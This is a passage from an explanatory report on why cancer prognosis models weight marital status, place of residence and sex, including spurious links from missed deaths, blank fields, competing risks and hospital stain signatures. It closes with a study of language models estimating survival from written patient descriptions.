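Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Modifiable Factors for the Association of Marital Status*, tried to measure the routes with a mediation analysis of 1.73 million SEER patients. This method combines two regressions. One predicts survival time from marital status and a possible intermediate step, such as surgery. The other uses marital status to predict whether a patient gets surgery. Together they split the survival gap into a part that runs through surgery and a part that does not. The table gives each route's share of the gap, with a dash where the share was below the researchers' 10% threshold.

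| Cancer | Through stage | Through surgery | Through chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | – | 52% | 38% |
| Pancreas | – | 29% | 29% |
| Prostate | – | 39% | – |
| Endometrium | 13% | – | – |
| Melanoma | 12% | – | – |
| Breast | 11% | – | – |
| Colon and rectum | 11% | – | – |

The shares for surgery and chemotherapy cannot be added together, because the researchers calculated them separately and many patients have both or neither. For the last four cancers, factors other than stage accounted for nearly 90% of the gap, and no single treatment accounted for as much as a tenth of it.

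The high shares for lung cancer also need caution. The method assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both treatment and survival. Surgeons do not usually operate on patients with weak hearts or lungs, and these patients also die sooner. SEER does not record such illnesses. If they are more common among the unmarried, some of the 52% attributed to surgery is due to differences in general health.

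#### Lung and pancreatic cancer

More recent studies of single cancers give smaller ratios than Aizer's overall figure, at least for lung cancer. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and competing risks of mortality in non-small cell lung cancer*, analysed 47,170 SEER patients diagnosed between 2010 and 2015. After adjustment for stage, surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy, the ratio for cancer death was 1.11 for unmarried patients compared with married patients. Their method treats death from other causes as a competing event, because a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of lung cancer.

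A study of SEER records paired 18,708 unmarried patients with similar married ones. After five years, 56.1% of the unmarried and 53.5% of the married had died of their cancer, and 13.0% and 11.7% had died of something else. That left 30.9% of the unmarried and 34.8% of the married alive. Deaths from other causes account for about a third of this 3.9-point gap, and better cancer treatment can hardly explain that third. Smoking might, since married people smoke less and smoking causes both kinds of death. SEER does not record smoking, however.

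*Studying the impact of marital status on diagnosis and survival prediction* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among patients with pancreatic cancer, the hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.32 for widowed patients, 1.14 for single patients and 1.13 for divorced or separated patients, all compared with married patients. The figure for widowed patients is doubtful because the researchers adjusted for age only as under 50 or 50 and over, and 94% of their 24,044 patients were in the older group. The adjustment therefore treats an 85-year-old widow and a 55-year-old wife as the same age, so it attributes part of the effect of age to widowhood. In Aizer's data the order was different, with 1.33 for patients who had never married and 1.24 for widowed patients.

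The same thing can happen in a prognosis model. If a developer enters age in two or three broad groups, changing "widowed" to "married" in an altered-input test also affects the prediction as if the patient were somewhat younger.

The meta-analysis *Marital status and survival in cancer patients* gives a ratio of 1.19 for cancer death among divorced or separated patients compared with married ones. Of 34 studies, 28 found that married patients did better and six found no association. The results varied between studies far more than chance would produce, so 1.19 is an average of different effects, and the ratio for any particular cancer may differ.

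#### Support, selection or undertreatment

Aizer and colleagues thought the remaining gap most likely arose because married patients keep to their treatment better. A spouse may also notice symptoms, push for a doctor's appointment and share the emotional burden. The researchers acknowledged that unmarried people might differ from married ones in ways that SEER does not record, but argued that whatever keeps some people from marrying cannot explain why widowed patients do worse, since they did marry. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because widowed people had often shared a household with someone who died early, and perhaps also that person's smoking, diet and income.

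If married patients live longer because they have more support, providing support should lengthen patients' lives. The trials that Aizer's team cites had mixed results. In an early trial, group therapy nearly doubled the survival time of women with metastatic breast cancer, but two later trials found no effect on survival. In another trial, patients with metastatic lung cancer who received early palliative care, which included treatment for depression and help with decisions, lived longer than those who received only standard care. These trials do not settle the question, because a weekly group does not provide the same support as a spouse at home.

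Joan DelFattore, a retired professor of English at the University of Delaware, offered a different explanation in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. After reviewing 84 articles based on SEER, she argued that doctors undertreat unmarried patients because they assume that these patients have nobody to help them. UDaily's *Death by Stereotype?* reports that when she had advanced gallbladder cancer in 2011, an oncologist asked about her marital status and then recommended a milder drug treatment than the standard one. She told him about her friends and relatives, but he did not want to risk serious side effects with "someone in your situation". She changed doctors and received the stronger treatment. In her review, she also found that almost all the articles equated marriage with social support, although the psychological studies they cited for this did not mention marriage.

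Treatment refusal, which some researchers had suggested is more likely among unmarried patients, could explain only a small part of the gap in surgery rates between married and unmarried patients. In an article in the NZ Herald, DelFattore cites SEER figures showing that 1,441 of 278,015 unmarried patients (0.5%) refused surgery their doctors had recommended. For radiotherapy the figure was 1,055 of 79,303 (1.3%). In the lung cancer study, 50.2% of married and 43.7% of unmarried patients had surgery. Refusals at the rate DelFattore reports could explain about half a percentage point of this 6.5-point difference, even if no married patient ever refused.

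*Factors Associated With Patient's Refusal of Recommended Cancer Surgery* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) examined 318,318 patients whose cancer had not spread to distant organs and who had no surgery. Of these, 3.5% had refused it. For another 6%, doctors had recommended an operation that did not take place for some other reason. In nearly all the remaining cases, doctors had not recommended surgery. Half of these patients had prostate cancer, for which radiotherapy or observation is often a sound choice, and this partly explains the low share of refusals. Among patients with breast or colorectal cancer who had no surgery, about 12% had refused it.

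Hu and colleagues report an odds ratio for refusal of 1.23 for unmarried patients, which seems to contradict DelFattore, but the ratio does not show how often unmarried patients refuse when a doctor recommends surgery. The study left out everyone who had the operation and compared patients who refused with patients whose recommended operation did not take place for other reasons.

The refusal figures suggest that the treatment gap most likely arises from doctors' recommendations. They do not show that the recommendations are biased, since a doctor may have good reasons that SEER does not record, such as a patient's heart disease. The sociologist Linda Waite told DelFattore that people with disabilities or other disadvantages are less likely to marry, and that doctors are justified in giving weight to marital status. Aizer agreed that doctors should ask about friends and other support, and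 that busy ones may use marital status as a shortcut. But he saw no need to study how often doctors recommend surgery to married and unmarried patients, since "you never know what goes into a decision". That seems too pessimistic, because SEER records whether surgery was recommended, and researchers could link this to hospital data on other illnesses.

Undertreatment could still help explain the gap that remains after adjustment for treatment, because SEER's treatment fields are crude. Chemotherapy appears only as "yes" or "no/unknown", and Aizer's team had no chemotherapy data. A registry would have recorded DelFattore as having received chemotherapy whether she took the mild drug or the strong combination. Any harm from the milder drug would then have become part of the weight for marital status. The same applies to missed radiotherapy sessions and drugs that patients stop taking early.

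The reason survival differs between groups doesn't matter for prediction alone, as long as the difference holds in new patients. But it matters a great deal when doctors use the predictions to choose treatment, because a model trained on undertreated patients could lead them to undertreat future patients.

### Place of residence

The survival gap between rural and urban patients ranges from large to almost none. *Geography as an Independent Determinant and Immuno‐Inflammatory Correlates of Long‐Term Oral Cancer* reports that five-year overall survival among 1,683 Indian patients with oral cancer was 42.1% in rural areas and 56.3% in urban ones. *Trends of Female Breast Cancer Incidence, Mortality, and Survival in Fujian Province* reports that age-adjusted five-year relative survival of women diagnosed with breast cancer in this Chinese province between 2018 and 2020 was 65.1% in rural areas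 and 75.9% in urban ones. The gap had almost vanished in the previous period, 2015 to 2017, when the figures were 68.6% and 69.5%. The unadjusted gap was between 7 and 11 percentage points in every period, which suggests that the gap is real and that the age-adjusted estimates are imprecise.

American results are less uniform. The review *Disparities in Lung Cancer Health Outcomes and Access to Lung Cancer Screening* reports that median survival with early lung cancer is 12 months shorter in the most rural counties. *Disparities Between Rural and Urban Patients With Prostate Cancer in Nebraska* reports no difference in overall survival, with or without adjustment for stage and age. In one study covered by the review *Unique Considerations in Caring for Rural Patients with Rectal Cancer*, urban patients did worse (hazard ratio 1.25) when the researchers adjusted only for demographic variables,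 but the difference disappeared after they added stage and treatment.

Studies disagree partly because they define "rural" differently. Some classify the patient's county and others the surrounding commuting area. One of the rectal cancer studies classified the hospital, so a farmer who travelled to a city for his operation counts as urban. The Nebraska researchers counted towns of moderate size as rural because of the large areas of countryside around them. A developer who takes a rural-urban ratio from the literature has to check that it refers to the same kind of place as the field in the model.

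#### Routes from address to survival

Distance and the supply of specialists affect treatment. The lung cancer review cites a study of 348,002 Americans diagnosed between 2000 and 2006, in which rural and urban patients were diagnosed at about the same stage. But rural patients with stage I cancer, which surgeons can often cure, were less likely to have surgery. The review mentions longer journeys to cancer centres, fewer chest surgeons and more illnesses besides cancer as possible reasons. Lung cancer treatment has changed a lot since 2006, so the gap may be different now.

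*Urban-rural residence location and cancer-specific mortality* found that rural patients in Lithuania had higher death rates from lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer than urban patients. Later diagnosis and less treatment explained most of the gap in lung cancer, and stage explained a moderate part of it in colorectal cancer. In ovarian cancer, the gap remained after adjustment for all measured factors. A model that includes stage and treatment would therefore need little or no weight for rural residence in Lithuanian lung cancer patients, but would still need one in ovarian cancer patients.

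Where patients live can also affect survival through hospital volume, the number of operations of a given kind that a hospital does each year. Patients tend to do better after complex operations in hospitals that do many of them, and such hospitals are mostly in cities. But the rectal cancer review includes a study that found no difference in cancer deaths between patients treated in rural and urban hospitals (hazard ratio 0.95 for urban hospitals). Rectal surgery may be common enough for rural surgeons to keep up their skills, or the hardest cases may have gone to urban hospitals.

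Insurance and income affect survival partly through where patients live and partly through their own circumstances. In the United States, uninsured people and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, may delay seeing a doctor because of the cost or have trouble finding a specialist who accepts them. Hu and colleagues found that they also had 1.41 times the odds of refusing surgery, in the same limited comparison as for marital status. Deprivation can matter more than geography. In the Indian data, ten-year survival was 30.1% for patients who could not read and 53.1% for those with a college education. That gap of 23 points compares with 13 points between rural and urban patients, though many of the rural patients probably had little schooling, so the two gaps overlap. Molinari (2025), in *From Diagnosis to Survivorship*, a review of social influences on cancer care,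 recommends wider Medicaid coverage, telemedicine and staff who guide patients through the system. Each of these would weaken a different link between address and survival, and a model trained on older data would not reflect the change.

Screening can raise survival figures by finding a cancer early enough to cure it, but also by making the diagnosis earlier, even if the patient lives no longer. Suppose a woman's cancer would kill her at 70 whatever doctors did. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, she survives three years. If a scan finds the cancer at 64, she survives six years and counts as a five-year survivor. Five-year survival will therefore be higher in areas where more people go to screening, by more than the lives saved can account for. A model that predicts survival from diagnosis should reflect this difference, but a patient who moves to such an area after her diagnosis does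 not benefit from its higher screening rate.

Measuring survival from diagnosis can also hide a disadvantage. In Nebraska, rural men with prostate cancer were 3.1 years younger than urban men at diagnosis and 4.2 years younger at death. Because they were younger at both, the time from diagnosis to death was about the same in the two groups, and a prognosis model would predict no difference between them.

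Population death rates can also mislead, because they count cancer deaths per 100,000 residents, most of whom do not have cancer. *A mixed-methods approach for understanding cancer center catchment area needs* reports that rural counties in Iowa had higher death rates from colorectal cancer than urban ones between 2015 and 2019. But the rural counties also had more new cases, which lead to more deaths even if each patient's chances are the same. For liver cancer, rural counties had fewer cases and fewer deaths. Neither comparison shows how long patients survive after diagnosis, so neither can justify a weight for county type in a prognosis model.

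#### When the area average is wrong for the person

Reading a county average, such as SEER's income figure, as a fact about a resident is an error that statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

In data from Chen, Yang and colleagues, who were studying a different question, married patients lived in counties where on average 32.0% of residents had an income below twice the federal poverty line, compared with 33.0% for unmarried patients. But 17.4% of the unmarried patients had Medicaid, compared with 6.1% of the married ones, and twice as many had no insurance. The county figures missed nearly all of the economic difference between the two groups. If a model includes county poverty but not insurance, it will probably attribute some of the effect of being poor to marital status.

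An invented example shows what this does to predictions. Suppose that five-year survival is 70% for insured patients and 50% for uninsured ones, wherever they live. In county A, 90% of patients have insurance, and in county B 60%. Average survival is then 68% in A and 62% in B. A model that knows the county but not the patient's insurance predicts these averages:

| Patient | True chance | Prediction | Error in points |
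|---|---|---|---|
| Insured, county A | 70% | 68% | −2 |
| Uninsured, county A | 50% | 68% | +18 |
| Insured, county B | 70% | 62% | −8 |
| Uninsured, county B | 50% | 62% | +12 |

The model's predictions exactly match the survival rates in both counties, 68% in A and 62% in B, so a developer who checked calibration by county would find no error. Yet the prediction is wrong for every patient. An altered-input test that changes a patient's county from B to A raises her predicted survival by six points, although moving would not change her chances unless she also got insurance.

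Every prediction is an average over some group, and the 70% for insured patients hides differences too. The problem with the county average is that it replaces facts a doctor could learn in a minute by asking, such as the patient's insurance, income and access to a car. A model that used these facts would rely less on the county.

Some facts about a place apply to nearly everyone who lives there. If the nearest chest surgeon is three hours away, rich and poor residents face the same distance, though it is a smaller obstacle for people who can afford a hotel. A county field is a fair measure of things that vary mainly between counties, such as the supply of surgeons, but it poorly captures differences that are mainly between neighbours.

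## How do models learn links that are not real?

Some patterns in training data are spurious correlations, which come from chance or from how people collected the data and do not hold in other data. For example, a registry may miss more deaths in one group than in another, or one hospital's tissue slides may be slightly pinker. A model learns such patterns just as it learns documented disparities. An altered-input test measures only how the model uses a field, so it cannot show on its own whether a link is spurious or reflects a documented disparity.

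### Missed deaths

Cancer registries learn of many deaths by matching their patients against official death records. *Detection of missed deaths in cancer registry data to reduce bias* describes how the match can fail in Germany. Somebody may have misspelt the name or swapped two digits of the birth date, or the patient may have moved to another federal state whose records the registry cannot search. The registry then assumes the patient is still alive. These "seemingly immortal patients" accumulate, so the error is worst in estimates of long-term survival. The study's method flagged missed deaths equal to 0.9% of deceased patients in the German data and 0.02% in SEER.

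Small averages like these can hide large differences between groups. Pinheiro, Morris and colleagues (2014) compared the four largest racial and ethnic groups in SEER and estimated that the registries missed 3% of cancer deaths among Hispanic and Asian patients, but less than 0.5% among black and white patients. They based the estimate on patients with highly lethal cancers whose records stopped early, few of whom could still have been alive.

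Suppose two groups have identical survival, but the registry misses 3% of deaths in one group and none in the other. If 40% of patients really survive five years, the first group's survival appears to be 41.8%, which implies a hazard ratio of about 0.95 in its favour. For a cancer that only 5% survive, apparent survival is 7.9% and the hazard ratio is about 0.85. This advantage comes entirely from the missed deaths, yet it is larger than the one women have over men in most SEER analyses. The distortion is greatest for the deadliest cancers because they have so few real survivors.

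One reason for the missing deaths is that many Hispanic patients return to their home countries at the end of life, according to *Cancer in Hispanic communities*. American death records are also hard to search without a Social Security number. *Mortality ascertainment of participants in the National Wilms Tumor Study*, which concerns a childhood kidney cancer, reports that a search of the national death index found half of the expected deaths among participants with a number on file and 18% among those without one. Ten years after enrolment, the study had lost touch with 35.5% of foreign-born participants and 12.2% of those born in the United States. It found no significant difference between the sexes.

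Missed deaths are therefore more likely to distort the weight for place than the weight for sex. Immigrant communities cluster in particular areas, and SEER-based models often include the county but not the country of birth. If some immigrants die abroad and their deaths are not recorded, such a model would link their county to longer survival than its patients really had.

Registries can reduce the error by following each patient only to the date they were last confirmed alive. Pinheiro and colleagues found that presuming patients alive until the study's cut-off date instead raised survival estimates by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points among Hispanic patients, depending on the cancer, and by 0.4 to 2.7 points among Asian patients. The stricter method still assumes that patients who drop out have the same prospects as those who remain. Pinheiro and colleagues found that non-white patients with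 a worse prognosis were more likely to have incomplete follow-up, so even the stricter figures are probably too high.

### Blank fields and regional coding

A blank field can predict survival as well as a completed one. Schelomo Marmor, McKenzie White and colleagues studied 328,030 SEER patients diagnosed between 2018 and 2020, as the American College of Surgeons (2026) reports in *Missing Patient Information in SEER Database May Create "Blind Spots" in Cancer Data*. Patients with missing data had much lower three-year survival:

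| Cancer | Complete data | Missing data | Implied hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 81% | 63% | 2.2 |
| Colon | 61% | 42% | 1.8 |
| Pancreas | 12% | 5% | 1.4 |
| Non-small cell lung | 27% | 17% | 1.4 |

Developers often exclude incomplete records, as Poorhasani and Iancu did. In the breast cancer data, 12% of patients had missing data, and excluding them raises the measured three-year survival rate from about 79% to 81%. The excluded patients are also more often old, rural or poor, so a model trained only on complete records would probably underestimate how badly rural patients do.

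If the developer keeps the incomplete records and makes "unknown" a category, the model learns to associate a blank field with a worse prognosis. There can be good reasons for this link. *Geographic disparities in colorectal cancer survival* explains that stage is often missing because doctors investigated the cancer only superficially, or because the registry first heard of the case from a death certificate. Stage was missing for 17.8% of patients over 75 and 8.6% of younger ones. But an oncologist who skips a question in an online calculator does so for a different reason, and the model would still lower the patient's predicted survival.

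The meaning of "unknown" also varies between registries. In *Breast cancer incidence, stage, treatment and survival in ethnic groups*, which covers South East England, the 36% of patients with no recorded ethnicity had a lower death rate than white women (hazard ratio 0.89 after full adjustment), the reverse of the American pattern. A model that learned the link between "unknown" and death in one of these registries would get its direction wrong in the other.

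Regional differences in coding can create false links with place in the same way. *The association between race and survival in glioblastoma patients in the US* cites research suggesting that SEER's radiotherapy records are unsuitable for comparing regions. Suppose that radiotherapy raises five-year survival from 60% to 70%, and that half of the patients in regions A and B receive it. Region A's registry records every treatment, but region B's records only half of them. Of every 100 patients in B, 75 are recorded as untreated. Because 25 of those 75 had radiotherapy, the group's survival is 63.3%, compared with 60% for untreated patients in A. A flexible model would learn that patients recorded as untreated do better in B. Changing such a patient's region from A to B in an altered-input test would therefore raise the predicted survival by about three points.

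Coding can also distort comparisons between groups of people. *Cancer survival for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians* combined data from eight registries, of which four identify Indigenous patients well and four do so poorly. The researchers estimate that the data may list up to 25% of Indigenous patients as non-Indigenous. These misclassified patients make up at most 0.2% of the non-Indigenous group, so they have little effect on its survival figures. But if they survive longer than the correctly recorded Indigenous patients, the Indigenous survival figures would be too low, and a model would learn too large a gap between the groups.

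### Deaths from other causes

Models of cancer-specific survival usually treat patients who die of something else as censored, as if they might still die of the cancer later. Statisticians call the other cause of death, such as a stroke, a competing risk.

Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, proved how large the resulting error is. Let T be the time at which the cancer would kill a patient if nothing else did so first. Censoring the other deaths amounts to estimating P(T < t), the chance of dying of the cancer by time t in a world without other causes of death. The patient's actual risk is the chance that T < t and that the cancer comes first. The relative overestimate is

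L(t) = [P(T < t) − P(T < t, cancer first)] / P(T < t)

The numerator is the chance that the cancer would have killed the patient by time t but something else did so earlier. Dividing it by P(T < t) turns it into a conditional probability:

L(t) = P(something else first | T < t)

For example, if the cancer would kill 40 of 100 patients within ten years but 10 of those 40 die of something else first, the true risk is 30%. A model that censors the other deaths gives 40%, and a quarter of that figure is error. If a younger group has the same 40% but loses only two of the 40 to other causes, its error is one twentieth. (The result assumes that the risks of the two kinds of death are independent among patients with the same inputs. Otherwise censoring does not recover P(T < t) either.)

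The gap between two groups' relative errors therefore equals the difference in how often another cause of death comes first. This affects marital status because, in the SEER study of paired lung cancer patients, the unmarried also died more often of other causes. If the ratio of cancer deaths to other deaths stayed constant over the five years, censoring the other deaths would raise the estimated share who died of the cancer from 56.1% to about 61.5% for the unmarried and from 53.5% to about 57.9% for the married. The gap between the two shares would grow from 2.6 points to about 3.5.

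More flexible models do not solve the problem. Jeanselme and colleagues simulated 25 datasets of 30,000 people each, with known true risks, and trained a classical regression model and three kinds of neural network on them. When the researchers censored the competing event, all four models overestimated risk by roughly the amount the theorem predicts.

Their measured example is heart disease, not cancer. They trained a neural network on 4,434 people from the Framingham Heart Study, once treating other deaths as a competing risk and once censoring them. At ten years, the C-index was 0.830 with competing risks and 0.829 with censoring, and the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) was 0.077 for both. US guidelines suggest cholesterol-lowering drugs for people over 40 with a ten-year risk of at least 10%. Under that rule, the competing-risks model spared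 1.8% of the population unnecessary treatment but left an additional 0.2% untreated who did develop heart disease. The extra overtreatment from censoring was 3.5 times as large for men as for women.

Deaths from other causes are unlikely to explain all of that difference, since they occurred in 18.9% of men and 16.8% of women. Heart disease was also almost twice as common in men, so more of them probably had predictions close to the cut-off.

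Censoring deaths from other causes is a valid way to compare how lethal two cancers are, but a doctor would be wrong to read the result as a patient's actual chance of dying of cancer. Censoring also requires knowing the cause of death. *Unknown causes of death in cancer patients* reports that 276,068 of about 3.4 million deaths among cancer patients in SEER data from 1992 to 2015 had no known cause. These patients had survived for 36 months on average, compared with 66 months for those with a known cause. If a developer censors these deaths as well, a group with more of them will appear to survive its cancer better.

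### The hospital as a shortcut

Models that predict survival from images of tissue are usually not given the patient's address, but they can often identify the hospital an image came from. Pathologists stain thin slices of a tumour pink and purple before examining them. The colours depend on the stain's formula and how long it stays on the slide, and scanners also differ.

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to identify the hospital that had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection with contributions from many hospitals. Across six cancers, the AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, and it still averaged above 0.85 after standard colour corrections. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics reached 0.62, so most of the signal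 probably came from how the slides were prepared and not from differences between the hospitals' patients.

Hospitals differ in their patients' outcomes as well as in their stains. Only two of the larger contributors of breast cancer slides had a majority of patients whose disease progressed within three years. A model that recognizes those hospitals' stains can predict progression without using any information about the tumour. CLP Magazine gives the example of a hospital with affluent patients and one with disadvantaged patients, where the model would predict better outcomes for any slide that looks as if it came from the first.

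To measure the effect, the researchers compared two kinds of cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation spreads each hospital's slides across the training and test data. The other kind keeps each hospital's slides together, so the model is always tested on hospitals it was not trained on.

| Prediction | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
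| Three-year progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Three-year progression, head and neck cancer | 0.614 | 0.548 |

Of 56 features that the networks could predict when hospitals were mixed, 20 were no longer detectable when hospitals were kept separate. The networks could no longer predict ancestry in breast cancer or progression in squamous lung cancer. Their accuracy declined much less for features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade.

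The survival results are less striking than they look, because an AUC of 0.589 was already poor and the lung group had only 227 patients. Keeping hospitals apart can also remove a real biological link if it exists in only one hospital. But the stain clearly influenced some predictions. Of the sites that contributed breast cancer slides, only the University of Chicago had mostly patients of African ancestry. Networks more often misclassified tissue from its patients of European ancestry as coming from patients of African ancestry when their training data included its slides.

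Training a network to recognize cancer may make it better at identifying which hospital a slide came from. In *Biased data, biased AI*, features from a network trained on everyday images identified the submitting institution with 70% accuracy. A network of the same design, trained to classify cancers on slides from the same collection, reached more than 86%. Most hospitals draw their patients from the surrounding area, so a slide-based model can be sensitive to where a patient lives even though its input has no residence field that a tester could change.

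### Traits that nobody entered

Slides also contain information about the patient. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), Chen, Verma and colleagues analysed 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They trained networks to predict sex, age group and self-reported race from tissue in 25 organs, leaving out organs such as the prostate and breast when predicting sex. The mean AUC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. For sex, it ranged from 0.59 in the pancreas to 0.97 in the stomach.

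Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally, so differences between hospitals are a less likely explanation here than in The Cancer Genome Atlas. Differences in disease explain only a little of the signal, since the AUC fell by about 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age group when the researchers compared only patients with similar diagnoses. A stricter form of training lowered the AUC for sex to 0.70, but most of that drop came from the training procedure, because it also occurred when the researchers grouped patients at random. They do not know which features of the tissue carry the signal. For race in skin samples, they suggest that it may come from pigmentation or from differences in which patients have a biopsy.

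A prognosis model can contain information about a patient's sex without using it to make predictions. Suppose a network reduces each slide to two numbers, one for how abnormal the cells look and one for features that differ between men and women. A researcher could infer the patient's sex from the second number, but if the network computes the prognosis from the first alone, changing the second has no effect. Average predictions can also differ between men and women without the model using sex, because men tend to have more advanced cancer. To show that the model uses sex, a researcher has to change or remove the sex-related signal and check whether the prediction changes.

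Some evidence that models use links that are not real comes from diagnosis. In December 2025, a team led from Harvard Medical School published a study that tested four pathology models on slides from 20 types of cancer. Caruso reports in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* that the models' accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of diagnostic tasks. For example, they had trouble telling subtypes of lung cancer apart in men and in African American patients.

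The researchers offer three explanations for unequal accuracy across groups. Some groups contribute fewer slides, some cancers are rarer in certain groups, and the models may rely on signs of mutations that are less common in some groups. The first two could make accuracy unequal even if the model never inferred anyone's sex or race. Chen and colleagues point out that unequal accuracy does not establish that a model uses demographic information.

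The team's remedy, FAIR-Path, adds a training step that pushes the network to emphasize differences between cancers and play down differences between demographic groups. This cut the disparities by about 88%, which suggests that demographic signals contributed to them. The same step would be harder to justify in a prognosis model, where it could also remove a documented disparity between men and women.

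Trafton, writing for MIT News, describes models that detect three conditions, such as an enlarged heart, from chest X-rays. The models that were best at predicting patients' demographics also had the largest accuracy gaps between groups. This correlation could have other causes, but forcing the models to discard demographic information reduced the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy. Some of the corrected models again had large gaps on data from five other hospitals, so a shortcut that developers remove at one hospital can return at another.

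A photo of a face shows even more about a person than a tissue slide does. In October 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, presented two tools based on a model trained on more than 42 million photos. *Single photo predicts your chances of surviving cancer treatment* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that one tool estimates a patient's biological age and the other the chance of survival. A face can show frailty, which matters to prognosis but is not recorded in registries. It also shows sex and approximate age, and perhaps signs of poverty, so a prediction from a photo might largely repeat what the doctor already has on file.

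Suchi Saria, a machine-learning researcher at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a way to test how much a patient's photo adds to a prediction of cancer survival (Schwitzer, 2026, *Predicting cancer survival from a single selfie?*). Researchers would make the best prediction they can from the information a clinician already has, then add the photo and measure the improvement. Miroslaw Bober of the University of Surrey said that "predicting an outcome is not the same as explaining it". He called the photo-based tool promising but not ready for clinical use, and wanted it tested against doctors' judgement and across hospitals and patient groups.

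Even if the photo improved predictions, Saria's experiment would not show which features were responsible. An altered-input test is difficult because editing a face to look like the other sex also changes its apparent age and health.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chance can also give an input a false weight, even when the records are perfect. In a Cox model with one yes/no input, the uncertainty in the weight depends on the number of deaths in each group, d1 and d2. The standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is approximately

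√(1/d1 + 1/d2)

If the true ratio for unmarried patients is 1.10 and the data include 500 deaths in each group, about 95% of datasets would give an estimate between 0.97 and 1.25. Some of the resulting models would predict slightly better survival for unmarried patients, and others would predict a disadvantage more than twice the real one. With 50,000 deaths in each group, the range narrows to about 1.09 to 1.11. A model trained on data from a single hospital is therefore much more likely to have a weight that is due to chance than one trained on a national registry.

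Large datasets don't remove the problem when two inputs nearly always occur together. Suppose that almost every rural county in the data is poor and almost every urban one is not. A Cox model needs a total weight of 0.2 for rural, poor counties to match the observed deaths, but the data barely constrain how it divides that weight between the two fields:

| Weight for "rural" | Weight for "poor" | Survival of a rural patient in a poor county | After changing only "rural" to "urban" |
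|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 53.6% | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 53.6% | 53.6% |

All three models give the same prediction for nearly every real patient, so they have almost the same C-index and calibration. But changing the county type adds 6.4 points in the first model, 3.3 in the second and nothing in the third. The model a developer ends up with may depend on the random split of the data or a software setting.

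Models have even more room to disagree about inputs that add little to accuracy. Shuffling marital status raised the random forest's prediction error by only 0.0004, so a model could use marital status quite differently without a noticeable loss of accuracy. This is probably part of the reason Dooling and colleagues' two lung cancer models reacted so differently to the same man's marital status, although they were almost equally accurate. The two versions of the heart disease network also treated men and women differently, although they had the same Brier score.

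When equally accurate models differ on the effect of an input, the data do not establish that effect, and any one model's sensitivity to that input is partly due to chance. Even when the models agree, the link may not be real, because models trained on the same registry learn from the same missed deaths and blank fields.

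## Do language models asked for a prognosis react to the same details?

Patients can now ask a chatbot how long they are likely to live with a cancer diagnosis. The large language model behind it was trained to predict text from a huge body of writing, not fitted to patients' survival times, so it has no weight for widowhood that a developer could read off or correct. If the word "widowed" changes its answer, the model may have learned the link from medical papers on marital status, from novels about lonely old people, or from both.

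A language model receives the patient's details as a written description. In a Cox model, a tester can change marital status from married to widowed and leave every other field alone. In a description, changing "she lives with her husband" to "she is a widow and lives alone" also changes the sentence's length, vocabulary and tone, any of which can alter the answer. An altered-input test on a language model therefore measures the combined effect of the fact and the wording.

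### Survival estimates from a written description

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models' survival predictions match real outcomes. The team, from Microsoft Research and the American hospital network Providence, used a method called Survprompt, in which a program turns each patient's record into a short paragraph. The paragraph might begin by describing a 58-year-old white woman who has smoked and has stage 3 lung cancer. The prompt asks the language model to answer as an expert oncologist and estimate the patient's chance of survival at every half-year from 0 to 10 years. These 21 estimates form a survival curve.

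The researchers tried nine OpenAI models and used GPT-5.6-Sol for their main results. They compared it with random survival forests trained separately for each cancer and dataset. The language model received no example patients. One dataset, MSK-CHORD, is public and covers about 25,000 patients. The other covers about 91,000 Providence patients. Both include lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic and prostate cancer, and the researchers tested the models on a fifth of each dataset. The table gives the average error in predicted survival time, in years.

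| Cancer and dataset | GPT-5.6-Sol | Random survival forest |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 | 6.58 |
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 | 2.16 |
| Pancreas, Providence | 2.93 | 2.77 |
| Colon and rectum, Providence | 7.71 | 6.54 |

The language model is nearly as accurate as the forests, but neither is precise. The lung cancer patients in MSK-CHORD had an average recorded survival time of 2.5 years, only slightly more than the average error. The prostate result is also less impressive than it looks, because about 65% of those patients were still alive when their records ended and the researchers had to estimate most of the survival times used to measure the error.

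GPT-5.6-Sol had a lower C-index than the forest for every cancer in both datasets. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, its C-index was 0.75 and the forest's was 0.82, even though the language model's error in years was smaller. This can happen because a model that gave every prostate patient the same sensible figure might have a modest average error, but its C-index would be 0.5. In the researchers' results, GPT-5.6-Sol also failed a calibration test for all five cancers in both datasets, although their discussion lists it as well calibrated for two of them at Providence.

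To see which facts the model relied on, the researchers removed parts of the lung cancer descriptions and recalculated the C-index:

| Facts supplied | GPT-5.6-Sol, MSK-CHORD | Forest, MSK-CHORD | GPT-5.6-Sol, Providence | Forest, Providence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Disease state, such as stage | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Demographics | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

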